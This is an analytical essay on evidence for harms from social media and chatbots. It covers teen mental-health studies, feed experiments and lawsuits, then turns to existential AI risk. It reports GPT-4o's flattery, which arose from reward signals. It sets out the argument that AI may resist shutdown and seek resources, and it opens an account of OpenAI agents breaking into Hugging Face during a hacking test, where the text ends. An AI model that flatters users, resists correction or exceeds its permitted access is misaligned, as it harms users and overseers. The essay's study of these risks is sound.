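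Researchers follow the same people over time to see whether heavy social media use or poor mental health comes first. Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reads the studies as showing that young people who already have mental-health problems go on to use social media more, or differently. Haidt thinks heavy use comes first. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, published in his newsletter After Babel, compares the two hypotheses. Haidt and Rausch cite a study of 6,595 American adolescents in which heavy use predicted later symptoms of anxiety and depression, and they say that the three studies Odgers relied on don't support her. They accept that some studies find effects in both directions. Whichever came first, a third factor could cause both, such as bullying at school that first drives a girl online and later makes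 her depressed.

Natural experiments are better evidence of cause. Economists have used the uneven rollout of fast broadband. If two similar districts differ mainly in when they were connected, a gap in mental health that opens afterwards is probably due to the connection. Haidt and Rausch list studies that found worse self-reported mental health in Germany, more hospital diagnoses of mental disorders in Italy, more diagnoses among adolescents in Spain and more suicides in the United States. Young people, and especially girls and women, were generally worst affected. They found one study with the opposite result, which attributed the improvement to better local economies. The weakness of this method is that broadband also brings games, pornography and late-night films, so the harm may not come from social media.

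One natural experiment isolates the effect of social media better. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, and symptoms of mental illness rose at colleges after it arrived. This supports Haidt's position more than Harris and Raskin's, because "curation AI" probably didn't cause the rise. Facebook launched its News Feed only in September 2006, so the version that reached most of those students had little or no recommender system.

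Young people report both harms and benefits from social media. In a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, 25% of American teenage girls said it harmed their mental health and 50% said it harmed their sleep, though 74% of teenagers said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives. In a survey of Americans aged 18 to 27 by Haidt and Rausch with the Harris Poll, nearly half wished TikTok had never existed and 34% said the same of Instagram, compared with 17% for Netflix. People can be wrong about what causes their own unhappiness, particularly after years of newspaper coverage blaming social media.

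The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues asked students how much they would need to be paid to give up social media apps for a month. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. If most other students on campus were giving the apps up too, students would on average have paid to take part. Students seem to use these platforms partly because everyone else does, which is hard to detect in studies where one person quits and her friends stay.

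### What 0.4% means

The best-known figure on the other side comes from a 2019 paper by Przybylski, of the Oxford Internet Institute, and the psychologist Amy Orben. They analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and Britain. The choice of survey questions and controls can change the result, so they ran the comparison in thousands of defensible ways. Digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* (2026) notes that eating potatoes accounted for about as much.

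An effect size measures how large a difference or association is, which is separate from whether it is statistically detectable. With 350,000 people, almost any association is detectable. The effect size used here is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for. That share is 0.004 for technology use and well-being, so their correlation is about −0.06. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 52 of every 100 teenagers in the heavier-using half are in the less happy half, compared with about 48 of every 100 in the lighter-using half. A parent who knew only how much a child used her phone could say almost nothing about how she was doing, which is why one side calls the association negligible.

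Haidt's side replies that an average can hide a harmed minority. The same 0.4% would appear if technology use made no difference to 90% of teenagers and the heaviest-using 10% were 0.21 SD worse off. With a difference of that size, if 10% of the other teenagers fell below some threshold for serious unhappiness, about 14% of the heaviest users would, which is two-fifths more. The 0.4% figure alone doesn't show whether the association is concentrated in this way.

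The results also depend on what is measured. "Digital technology use" includes television and games, and "well-being" includes much besides depression. Haidt and Rausch point to a review of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, which found that social media use had a correlation of 0.01 with a broad measure of well-being, but 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. They also cite a reanalysis that found much larger associations for girls when it separated social media from other screen use, and depression and anxiety from other aspects of well-being. Using these narrower measures seems fair, although a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in anxiety.

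Haidt also replies that social media can harm a whole group, including members who don't use it. If a class of teenagers moves its social life online and stops meeting after school, a girl without a phone is lonely too. In the extreme case, where everyone loses the same amount of well-being, the correlation between use and well-being within the class is zero. Orben and Przybylski's method can't detect such an effect, so Haidt needs the broadband studies, or something like them, to show that it exists.

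The Happier Lives Institute, which compares ways of improving well-being, has made a similar point. According to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026), the institute grants that many scholars would consider an effect of 0.09 SD trivial, but argues that the same effect across millions or billions of young users could be a substantial harm. Both views can be right, because a small harm to each user can add up to a large total.

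### Experiments on quitting

Experiments that pay or ask randomly chosen people to leave social media avoid the question of whether the use or the harm came first. Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran some of the largest. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, published in 2020, they recruited 2,743 Facebook users and kept the 61% who were willing to leave for four weeks in exchange for less than $102. They paid a random subset of that group to deactivate their accounts before the 2018 midterm elections. In 2020, they worked with Meta on two larger experiments. Some people left Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the presidential election, while the control group left for only the first of those weeks.

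The table compares their results with two attempts to pool smaller experiments. A positive number means that people felt better.

| Experiments | People | Improvement, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| 32 trials pooled by Burnell and colleagues | 5,544 | 0.19 for depression, 0.28 for anxiety, 0.22 for well-being |
| 27 studies pooled by Christopher Ferguson | Not compared here | 0.09, not distinguishable from zero |
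| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook, 2018 | About 1,670 | 0.09 for well-being |
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | 0.06 for emotional state |
| Allcott and colleagues, Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | 0.04 for emotional state |

Haidt and Rausch object that Ferguson mixed very different experiments. When other researchers split his data by the length of the break from social media, breaks of under a week made people feel worse by 0.175 SD and longer ones made them feel better by 0.156 SD. Withdrawal would explain that pattern. But researchers can choose such a split after seeing the results, so the pattern would be more convincing if it appeared in new data.

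The larger experiments found smaller effects. Their participants were mostly adults, and in 2020 the controls had also taken a week off, which would shrink the difference. In an exploratory analysis, the Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25, roughly the group Haidt worries about. However, a placebo control is impossible because people know when they have quit Instagram. Many have also heard that quitting should make them feel better, which could inflate the effect.

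Haidt and Rausch's estimate of the effect on a population depends heavily on the effect size used. They take a well-being scale with an average of 51 and an SD of 7, on which a score below 41 indicates probable depression. About 7.7% of people score that low. If everyone improves by 0.22 SD, the share falls to about 5%, which is the drop of roughly a third that they report. If everyone improves by 0.06 SD, the figure from the 2020 Facebook experiment, the share falls to 6.8%, a drop of about a ninth. Both calculations assume that everyone improves by the same amount and that the effect lasts.

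### The critics and the expert panels

Odgers (2024), reviewing Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* in *Nature*, called him a gifted storyteller but said his account still lacked evidence. She cited an analysis of 72 countries that found no consistent association between well-being and the spread of social media, and a large American study of brain development that found no drastic changes linked to digital technology. The 72-country analysis used surveys of people aged 15 and over, so it missed the 11- to 13-year-old girls whom Haidt considers most vulnerable. Haidt replied in *Persuasion* that Odgers was wrong to say he had no evidence of causation, and that her alternative explanation didn't fit the facts.

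Researchers still disagree. In an April 2026 TED talk, discussed in Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, Odgers argued that banning teenagers from social media is a mistake. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025), answering critics of their own work, complained of overconfident claims without scientific rigour from Netflix, Substack and popular books. That complaint is less fair to Haidt and Rausch's 2026 chapter than to much of what came before it, because they can now cite randomized trials and natural experiments.

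A better argument for the critics is that other influences are larger. Commbox's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) compared teenagers at the 10th and 90th percentiles of social media use, and did the same for their sense of belonging at school. For girls in Britain and Ireland, the difference in life satisfaction was four times larger for belonging than for social media, and across 47 countries it was six times larger. Those are correlations too, and social media could itself affect whether a girl feels she belongs.

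Official bodies have not settled whether social media harms young people. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared three American reports from 2023 and 2024. The National Academies of Sciences concluded that the literature did not support the claim that social media "causes changes in adolescent health at the population level" (quoted in Mansfield et al., 2025). The Surgeon General found too little evidence to call the platforms sufficiently safe and wanted tighter limits on children's access. The American Psychological Association concluded that social media was neither inherently good nor bad for young people.

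The National Academies and the Surgeon General could both be right, though they sound as if they disagree about the facts. The evidence can be too limited to show that social media harms a population and also too limited to show that it is safe. They disagree about who has the burden of proof.

Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski also found that the three reports had less than 1% of their sources in common. Length explains some of this, since the National Academies wrote 287 pages while one of the Psychological Association's advisories ran to six. Still, each body based its summary of "the science" on a largely different set of papers.

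In a 2025 consensus study led by the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro, more than 120 researchers from 11 disciplines rated 26 claims about phones, social media and adolescents. Over 90% accepted that adolescent mental health had declined in several Western countries and that heavy use was associated with problems such as disturbed attention. The researchers agreed much less firmly on causes than on associations, and they described the evidence for age limits and school phone bans as preliminary. Haidt and Rausch presented the study as showing that most experts share their concerns, which is true, though experts can share those concerns and still think the average effect is small.

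### Company documents and the trials

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released thousands of internal documents that became known as the Facebook Files. In one internal study covering six countries, a third of teenage girls said Instagram had made them feel worse about their bodies, and 22% said it had made them feel better. This is no better evidence of causation than Pew's surveys, since it also relies on young people's opinions of what affects them. The study is important because Facebook had the results and kept them private.

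Lawyers for American school districts later obtained documents about Project Mercury, an experiment that Meta ran with the research firm Nielsen in 2020. Meta asked a random group of users to leave Facebook for a week. According to Meta's own summary, they reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, but it doesn't say how much less. Meta stopped the work and dismissed the results as "tainted" by press coverage of the company. Meta had an interest in dismissing them, but its objection is the placebo problem again, which applies equally to experiments with results that favor Meta.

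Some documents record events, which need less interpretation. Arturo Béjar, another whistleblower, led a survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users in which 13% of those aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week. In 2022, Snap was getting about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion (blackmail over sexual images). These figures are enough to show a large problem, but Haidt and Rausch aren't always careful with them. They apply Béjar's 13% to 39 million American social media users aged 10 to 19 and get 5.7 million victims a week, though 13% of 39 million is about 5.1 million. Most of those users are also outside the 13-to-15 age group, and some aren't on Instagram.

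Courts have considered some of this evidence. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman known as KGM (*Snapchat settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta has appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). It maintains that Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from many claims over what users post, should have barred the case. More than 3,000 similar cases are pending in Los Angeles and more than 3,800 in federal court (Asianet Newsable, *Meta, Snap Reportedly Face New US Trial*).

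The verdict for KGM was about one person. The companies could have been negligent towards her even if most users came to no harm, so the jury didn't have to decide whether the average teenager was worse off or whether social media caused a national rise in depression. A New Mexico jury also found Meta liable for harms to children, and the penalties there came to $942 million, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). A New Mexico judge's $25 billion order in October concerned the misuse of people's data, so it is not evidence about mental health.

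Thousands of cases are still pending, and most of the others chosen for trial have been settled or dropped without findings. In August Meta settled with nearly every American state, agreeing to pay about $18 billion and to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers. The second Los Angeles trial ended in early November, before opening statements, when Snap became the last of four companies to settle. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. This makes it harder to learn what the companies knew.

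### Australia's restriction

In December 2025 Australia began requiring the main platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Haidt's critics had been asking for an experiment like this, in which a whole generation would leave social media together, but most stayed on.

The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% just before the law took effect to 42.1% three months later, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026). The Commissioner oversees the law, and its academic partner is a laboratory at Stanford. Half of the children who still had an account said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age. Meanwhile, the platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Commissioner data reported by Social Media Today. This total can be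 large even though the share of children with an account fell by only ten percentage points, because one child can have several accounts and may not use all of them.

Courtney Barnes and colleagues at the University of Newcastle, in Australia, followed 408 adolescents over the same period and found that more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms (Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026)). They also found no meaningful difference in use between teenagers just under the age limit and those just over it. Outlook India's *85 Pc Of kids Are Still Using Social Media Despite Ban* (2026) adds that the study may have been too small to detect one.

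Most children told the eSafety Commissioner that their well-being had changed little or not at all, but this is weak support for Odgers's side. If every child who gave up their accounts gained 0.22 SD in well-being, the pooled figure that Haidt uses, a fall of ten percentage points in account ownership would raise the average by about 0.02 SD. The survey would probably miss so small a change, because its main analysis covered only 803 children, according to CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*. Australia has also mostly tested weak age checks so far. About two-thirds of the teenagers in the Newcastle study had encountered an age check, but the most common kind just asked them to state their age, Outlook India reports.

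Two early changes are relevant to the idea that teenagers stay on social media because their friends do. The share of children who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. But a third of parents didn't know that their child had used social media in the previous month, up from 23.3%. The evaluation continues until late 2027.

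### Polarization

Haidt also blames social media for political damage. In the March lecture reported by MIT, he showed data on the decline of democracy worldwide since the 2010s and said that digital technology had "divided us". This argument again relies on timing, but researchers have also studied social media's political effects in large experiments.

Experiments in which people stopped using social media have produced different results on political polarization. In 2018, Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the platform, and an index of polarization fell by 0.16 SD, mainly because the users' views on issues moved closer together. Their dislike of the other party did not change detectably. In the much larger 2020 experiments, leaving Facebook or Instagram for six weeks had effects close to zero on both kinds of polarization.

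Other academics worked with Meta during the 2020 election to change what people saw while still using its platforms. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some of 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarization didn't change significantly. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,377 Facebook users and found no measurable effect on eight measures of political attitudes.

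In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues criticized the chronological-feed experiment in a letter to *Science*. Around the election, Meta had introduced emergency measures that changed its algorithm, and the share of misinformation in users' feeds had fallen by at least 24%. Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that contained less misinformation than usual.

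 The criticism matters most for misinformation and somewhat less for polarization, on which Nyhan and colleagues also found nothing with a different change.

A more targeted experiment did find an effect. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published a study of 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and moved them up or down the feed for ten days. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which had a larger sample and covered several platforms, also reduced polarization by reordering posts.

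These results are compatible because the studies tested different changes. The chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram didn't remove hostile posts, and it showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so it was a poor test of a calmer feed. Piccardi and colleagues directly changed people's exposure to hostile posts. Ranking can therefore shift how people feel about their political opponents, but the shift over ten days was small, and nobody knows whether such shifts add up over years or soon fade.

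All of these experiments also share the limitation Haidt raises in the case of teenagers. Researchers changed the feeds of thousands of people, while politicians, newspapers and everyone else's feeds stayed the same. If social media polarizes a country by changing what politicians say to get attention, a person who leaves Facebook for six weeks is still exposed to that effect.

### What the first-contact argument can use

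Harris and Raskin can point to serious direct harms, such as sextortion, and to fairly good evidence that heavy social media use makes some adolescents more anxious or depressed. This research doesn't support the claim that the technology "broke humanity" or caused the breakdown of democracy. Experiments have found small or near-zero effects on the average user, and the larger effects on whole societies that might justify such language remain mostly a hypothesis.

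The company documents give them firmer support, because their argument is mainly about incentives. According to an internal email to the head of Instagram, the company's overall goal was still "total teen time spent". A senior data scientist warned colleagues that rewarding repeat visits gave them a reason to make the product more addictive. The conclusion that a company competing for users may learn of a harm and continue the practice that causes it does not depend on Haidt's population estimates.

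Australia's experience supports the argument that a society can hardly change a technology it already depends on. The government tried to keep children off social media, with the support of about two-thirds of parents, but three months later most of the children who had accounts still had them. This is a failure of enforcement, which Australia may yet correct.

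## Chatbots as the case where the two concerns meet

In "The AI Dilemma", Harris and Raskin had to argue by analogy from social media feeds to language models. Chatbots have since given them a more direct case. Teenagers confide in ChatGPT and in companion apps such as Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. The companies can tune these products to increase use and attachment, much as social media companies tuned feeds. But the models behind ChatGPT also write software and plan tasks, and OpenAI trains them with methods that people worried about existential risk expect companies to use on far more capable systems. When a chatbot harms a lonely teenager, the failure could be evidence for both concerns, depending on its cause.

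People get attached to a conversation more easily than to a list of videos. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) discuss ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot whose users thought it understood them. They propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind in fluent text, as people perceive faces in clouds. They think this may happen even when people know they are talking to a computer. Companies can strengthen the impression by giving the software a name, a voice or emotional language.

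Harris said in the talk that the new models weren't optimizing for anything in particular. This was already doubtful in 2023, because OpenAI had used human ratings to train ChatGPT before launching it. By 2025 the company was also training on ratings from ordinary users.

### How approval turns into flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's main models at the time, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company withdrew it within days and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

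OpenAI starts with a model that can continue text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

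Suppose a man with no savings tells ChatGPT that he will quit his job tomorrow to sell scented candles. A candid answer mentions his lack of savings, and a flattering one calls him brave. In this invented example, the main reward signal gives the candid answer 0.80 and the flattering one 0.50, but 60% of users would give a thumbs-up to the candid answer and 90% to the flattering one. OpenAI then considers two changes. One would make thumbs-up ratings 40% of the score, and the other would incidentally raise the flattering answer to 0.65 on the main signal.

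| Training set-up | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Thumbs-up ratings added | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Other adjustment only | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Both changes | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The candid answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the two changes together put the flattering answer ahead, and training then makes it more common even if nobody at the company wanted that. Similarly, OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they seemed to have weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

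OpenAI's tests before launch mostly missed the sycophancy. The company gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a test like this too. None of the evaluations that OpenAI required before a launch specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who tried it liked it.

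A thumbs-up is closer to a considered judgement than a click is, so the episode also gives reason to doubt that asking users what they value would fix feeds.

Other models have the same problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. In their two experiments with 1,604 people, participants who received sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the advice more highly and were more willing to use the model again. A company that trained its model on these ratings would therefore make it more sycophantic.

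OpenAI corrected the April update quickly. It finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, and nothing in the software interfered with the correction. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025 and replace it with GPT-5, some users protested that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. It stayed in the consumer app until 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. This fits Harris and Raskin's premise that a technology is hard to change once people depend on it, although OpenAI eventually removed the model.

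### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. He had been having sexualized conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his death. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that Google was a defendant because of its ties to Character.AI, whose co-founders it had hired in 2024.

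The judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge asks whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so the ruling didn't establish that the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

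In January 2026, before any trial, the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case, along with others in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

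Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT isolated him from the people who loved him and became his "suicide coach". In CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*, his father says that Adam mentioned suicide about 250 to 270 times over seven months and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,300 times.

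OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 court filing, it said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides' counts could be right. A reply that urges someone to call a helpline may also mention suicide, so the father's count of 1,300 probably includes some of OpenAI's 100. A court would have to examine the other replies. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

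The withdrawn update can't have caused either death. OpenAI began releasing it 13 days after Adam died, and Setzer used another company's product. Matthew Raine calls the chatbot his son used "sycophantic", and earlier versions of GPT-4o may well have been, but the family would have to show that from Adam's conversations.

The Center for Humane Technology has said it gave technical advice to the plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases. So when Harris cites the deaths as evidence about AI companies, he is discussing cases in which his organisation has helped the plaintiffs.

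The Raines' suit is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026 a California court brought 12 cases together in San Francisco (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The court grouped them because they raised common questions of law and fact; it did not find that ChatGPT is defective (Tech Justice Law, *Case Update*). By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In December the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026).

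Other rulings have also been procedural. A separate suit concerns a man who killed his mother and himself after long use of ChatGPT. In April 2026 a federal judge let it continue, holding that similar claims in state court did not displace the federal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026).

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that endanger children and had misled the public about its safety. Some of them also asked the courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI shows that it is aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. The states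 raise both concerns in the same lawsuits, but proof that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT would not show that a self-improving system is dangerous. The states also cite cybersecurity incidents involving AI, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), and these are closer to the concern about existential risk.

### What the studies and company figures measure

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a four-week trial with 981 adults. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The participants who used it most each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people.

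But participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, and lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Surveys of teenagers and social media have the same weakness. The comparisons between randomly assigned groups were less alarming and more mixed. For instance, personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce dependence. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether people would have been better off without one.

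In a related study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. They found that emotional use was concentrated in a small group of heavy users. An average across all users could easily hide harm to that group. Haidt makes the same argument about small average effects from social media.

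Some evidence also suggests that chatbots can help. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression symptoms among those with depression had fallen by 51% on average, much more than in a control group on a waiting list. Some of that improvement may have come from participants expecting treatment to work. The researchers also built Therabot for therapy and monitored its conversations, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT or Character.AI.

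In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These estimates cover everyone who appeared to be in crisis, including anyone the chatbot helped, so they don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of the crises.

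It is hard to tell whether 0.15% is high. The share over a year would still be 0.15% if the same people appeared every week, but 7.8% if different people did. In an American government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, so the rate among ChatGPT's users could be well below or well above that. The two figures also measure different things, since one comes from survey answers and the other from software that labels conversations.

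The number of lawsuits isn't a rate either. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect on its 800 million users and they died at that rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year. Several dozen lawsuits can't show whether the true number is higher or lower. The small number of lawsuits isn't reassuring, because a 1% increase in suicides would mean about 720 more deaths a year and might never be visible in the courts.

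Researchers would need to compare similar people who do and don't use a particular chatbot, or who use different versions of it, and follow them for long enough to observe serious harm. OpenAI could do some of this by introducing safeguards for randomly chosen groups of users at different times. It would still need information about what happened to people after they closed the app, which chat records don't contain.

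### Could the company have prevented it?

Harris and Raskin think AI companies are repeating the social-media pattern. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025), a listener asks why companies would give expensive AI to children who have no money. Raskin answers that companies want to reach users young because people tend to keep using the products they grew up with, and he compares this to cigarettes. Harris adds that investors value users by what they may spend over a lifetime, and that intimate conversations with children are training data that rivals lack.

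Harris and Raskin connect this to the race for more powerful AI. In their account, a new model attracts users, the users help attract investment and supply data, and the company spends the money on engineers and computing power for the next model. An executive who believes that the winner will dominate the world can then treat a teenager's suicide and the resulting lawsuit as "acceptable collateral damage". This explains why a company might release a chatbot too soon. But they don't show how much children's conversations improve a model, and according to OpenAI's account of the April update, the company misread its tests, which could happen without a race.

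Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew a different lesson from Adam Raine's death. He told *The Guardian* in September 2025 that OpenAI had not intended the chatbot's behaviour, and that a failure of this kind would be catastrophic in a much more intelligent system. Existential-risk advocates focus on the fact that developers shape a model by rewarding its outputs and can't be sure what other behaviour they have rewarded.

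The April update supports that argument only modestly. OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy and overrode the doubts of people who noticed something wrong, so ordinary carelessness explains much of the failure. The weakening of safeguards in long conversations is better evidence, because OpenAI had been trying to make those safeguards work. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. Developers could improve the behaviour considerably but not guarantee it. Loss of control would require a system that resists correction, and neither case involved one.

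Present-harm critics are more likely to see a defective product whose maker should pay for the damage. They don't need to settle whether a model has goals. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors warned in their 2021 paper on large language models that people readily read meaning and intention into fluent text. Talk of an AI that "wanted" to isolate a boy can also distract from the people who decided to sell him access to it.

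The lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death makes this argument in detail. Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o had coached her off her medication. Their lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models treat copyright as a firm limit that users can't override, but give less authority to guidance on regulated medical advice. They conclude that OpenAI knew how to build the protection she needed. A written rule doesn't prove that the model would have obeyed it, so the lawyers would still need evidence that a firmer limit works in practice. OpenAI calls the case heartbreaking and says Wan used a model it has since discontinued.

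OpenAI also disputes that product liability law applies to ChatGPT. In October 2026, defending three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, it argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). If courts agree, families will find it harder to use product liability even where they can show that a design choice contributed to a death.

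Less alarmed researchers say that all three readings start from terrible cases whose frequency nobody knows. Confiding in a chatbot may also have helped some people survive a crisis, and they have no reason to sue. That is a good argument against estimating the average effect from court filings. It is a weaker defence of a particular design, because OpenAI could remove the flattery and keep whatever helps those people, as it assumed when it withdrew the April update.

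## Existential risk, sudden and gradual

Nothing in the software stopped OpenAI from withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, but people who warn of existential risk fear a later system that would obstruct its own withdrawal. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh traces their argument to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 about machines dominating humanity, and to the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. The modern version has four premises.

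1. AI systems may come to exceed people at most of the abilities that matter for getting things done, such as planning, science, persuasion and hacking.
2. The goals of such a system may differ from what people want.
3. Many different goals would give it reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. People may then be unable to correct or stop it.

If all four hold, people could lose control for good, and a system that had no use for them might also kill them.

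Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a strong version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that if any company builds a superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) with anything like present methods, everyone will almost certainly die. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues defend a more moderate version in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that nobody knows how to rule out this outcome with AI agents (systems that pursue goals by acting on their own). They would rather build AI that explains and predicts without acting.

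An objection can refute one version of the argument but hardly weaken the other. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets about 6% for all four together. That is far below what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but Bengio could still say that a 6% risk is far too high.

Until recently both versions relied mostly on thought experiments and small laboratory tests. The advocates now have a large real incident to cite.

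### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into its systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, did the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

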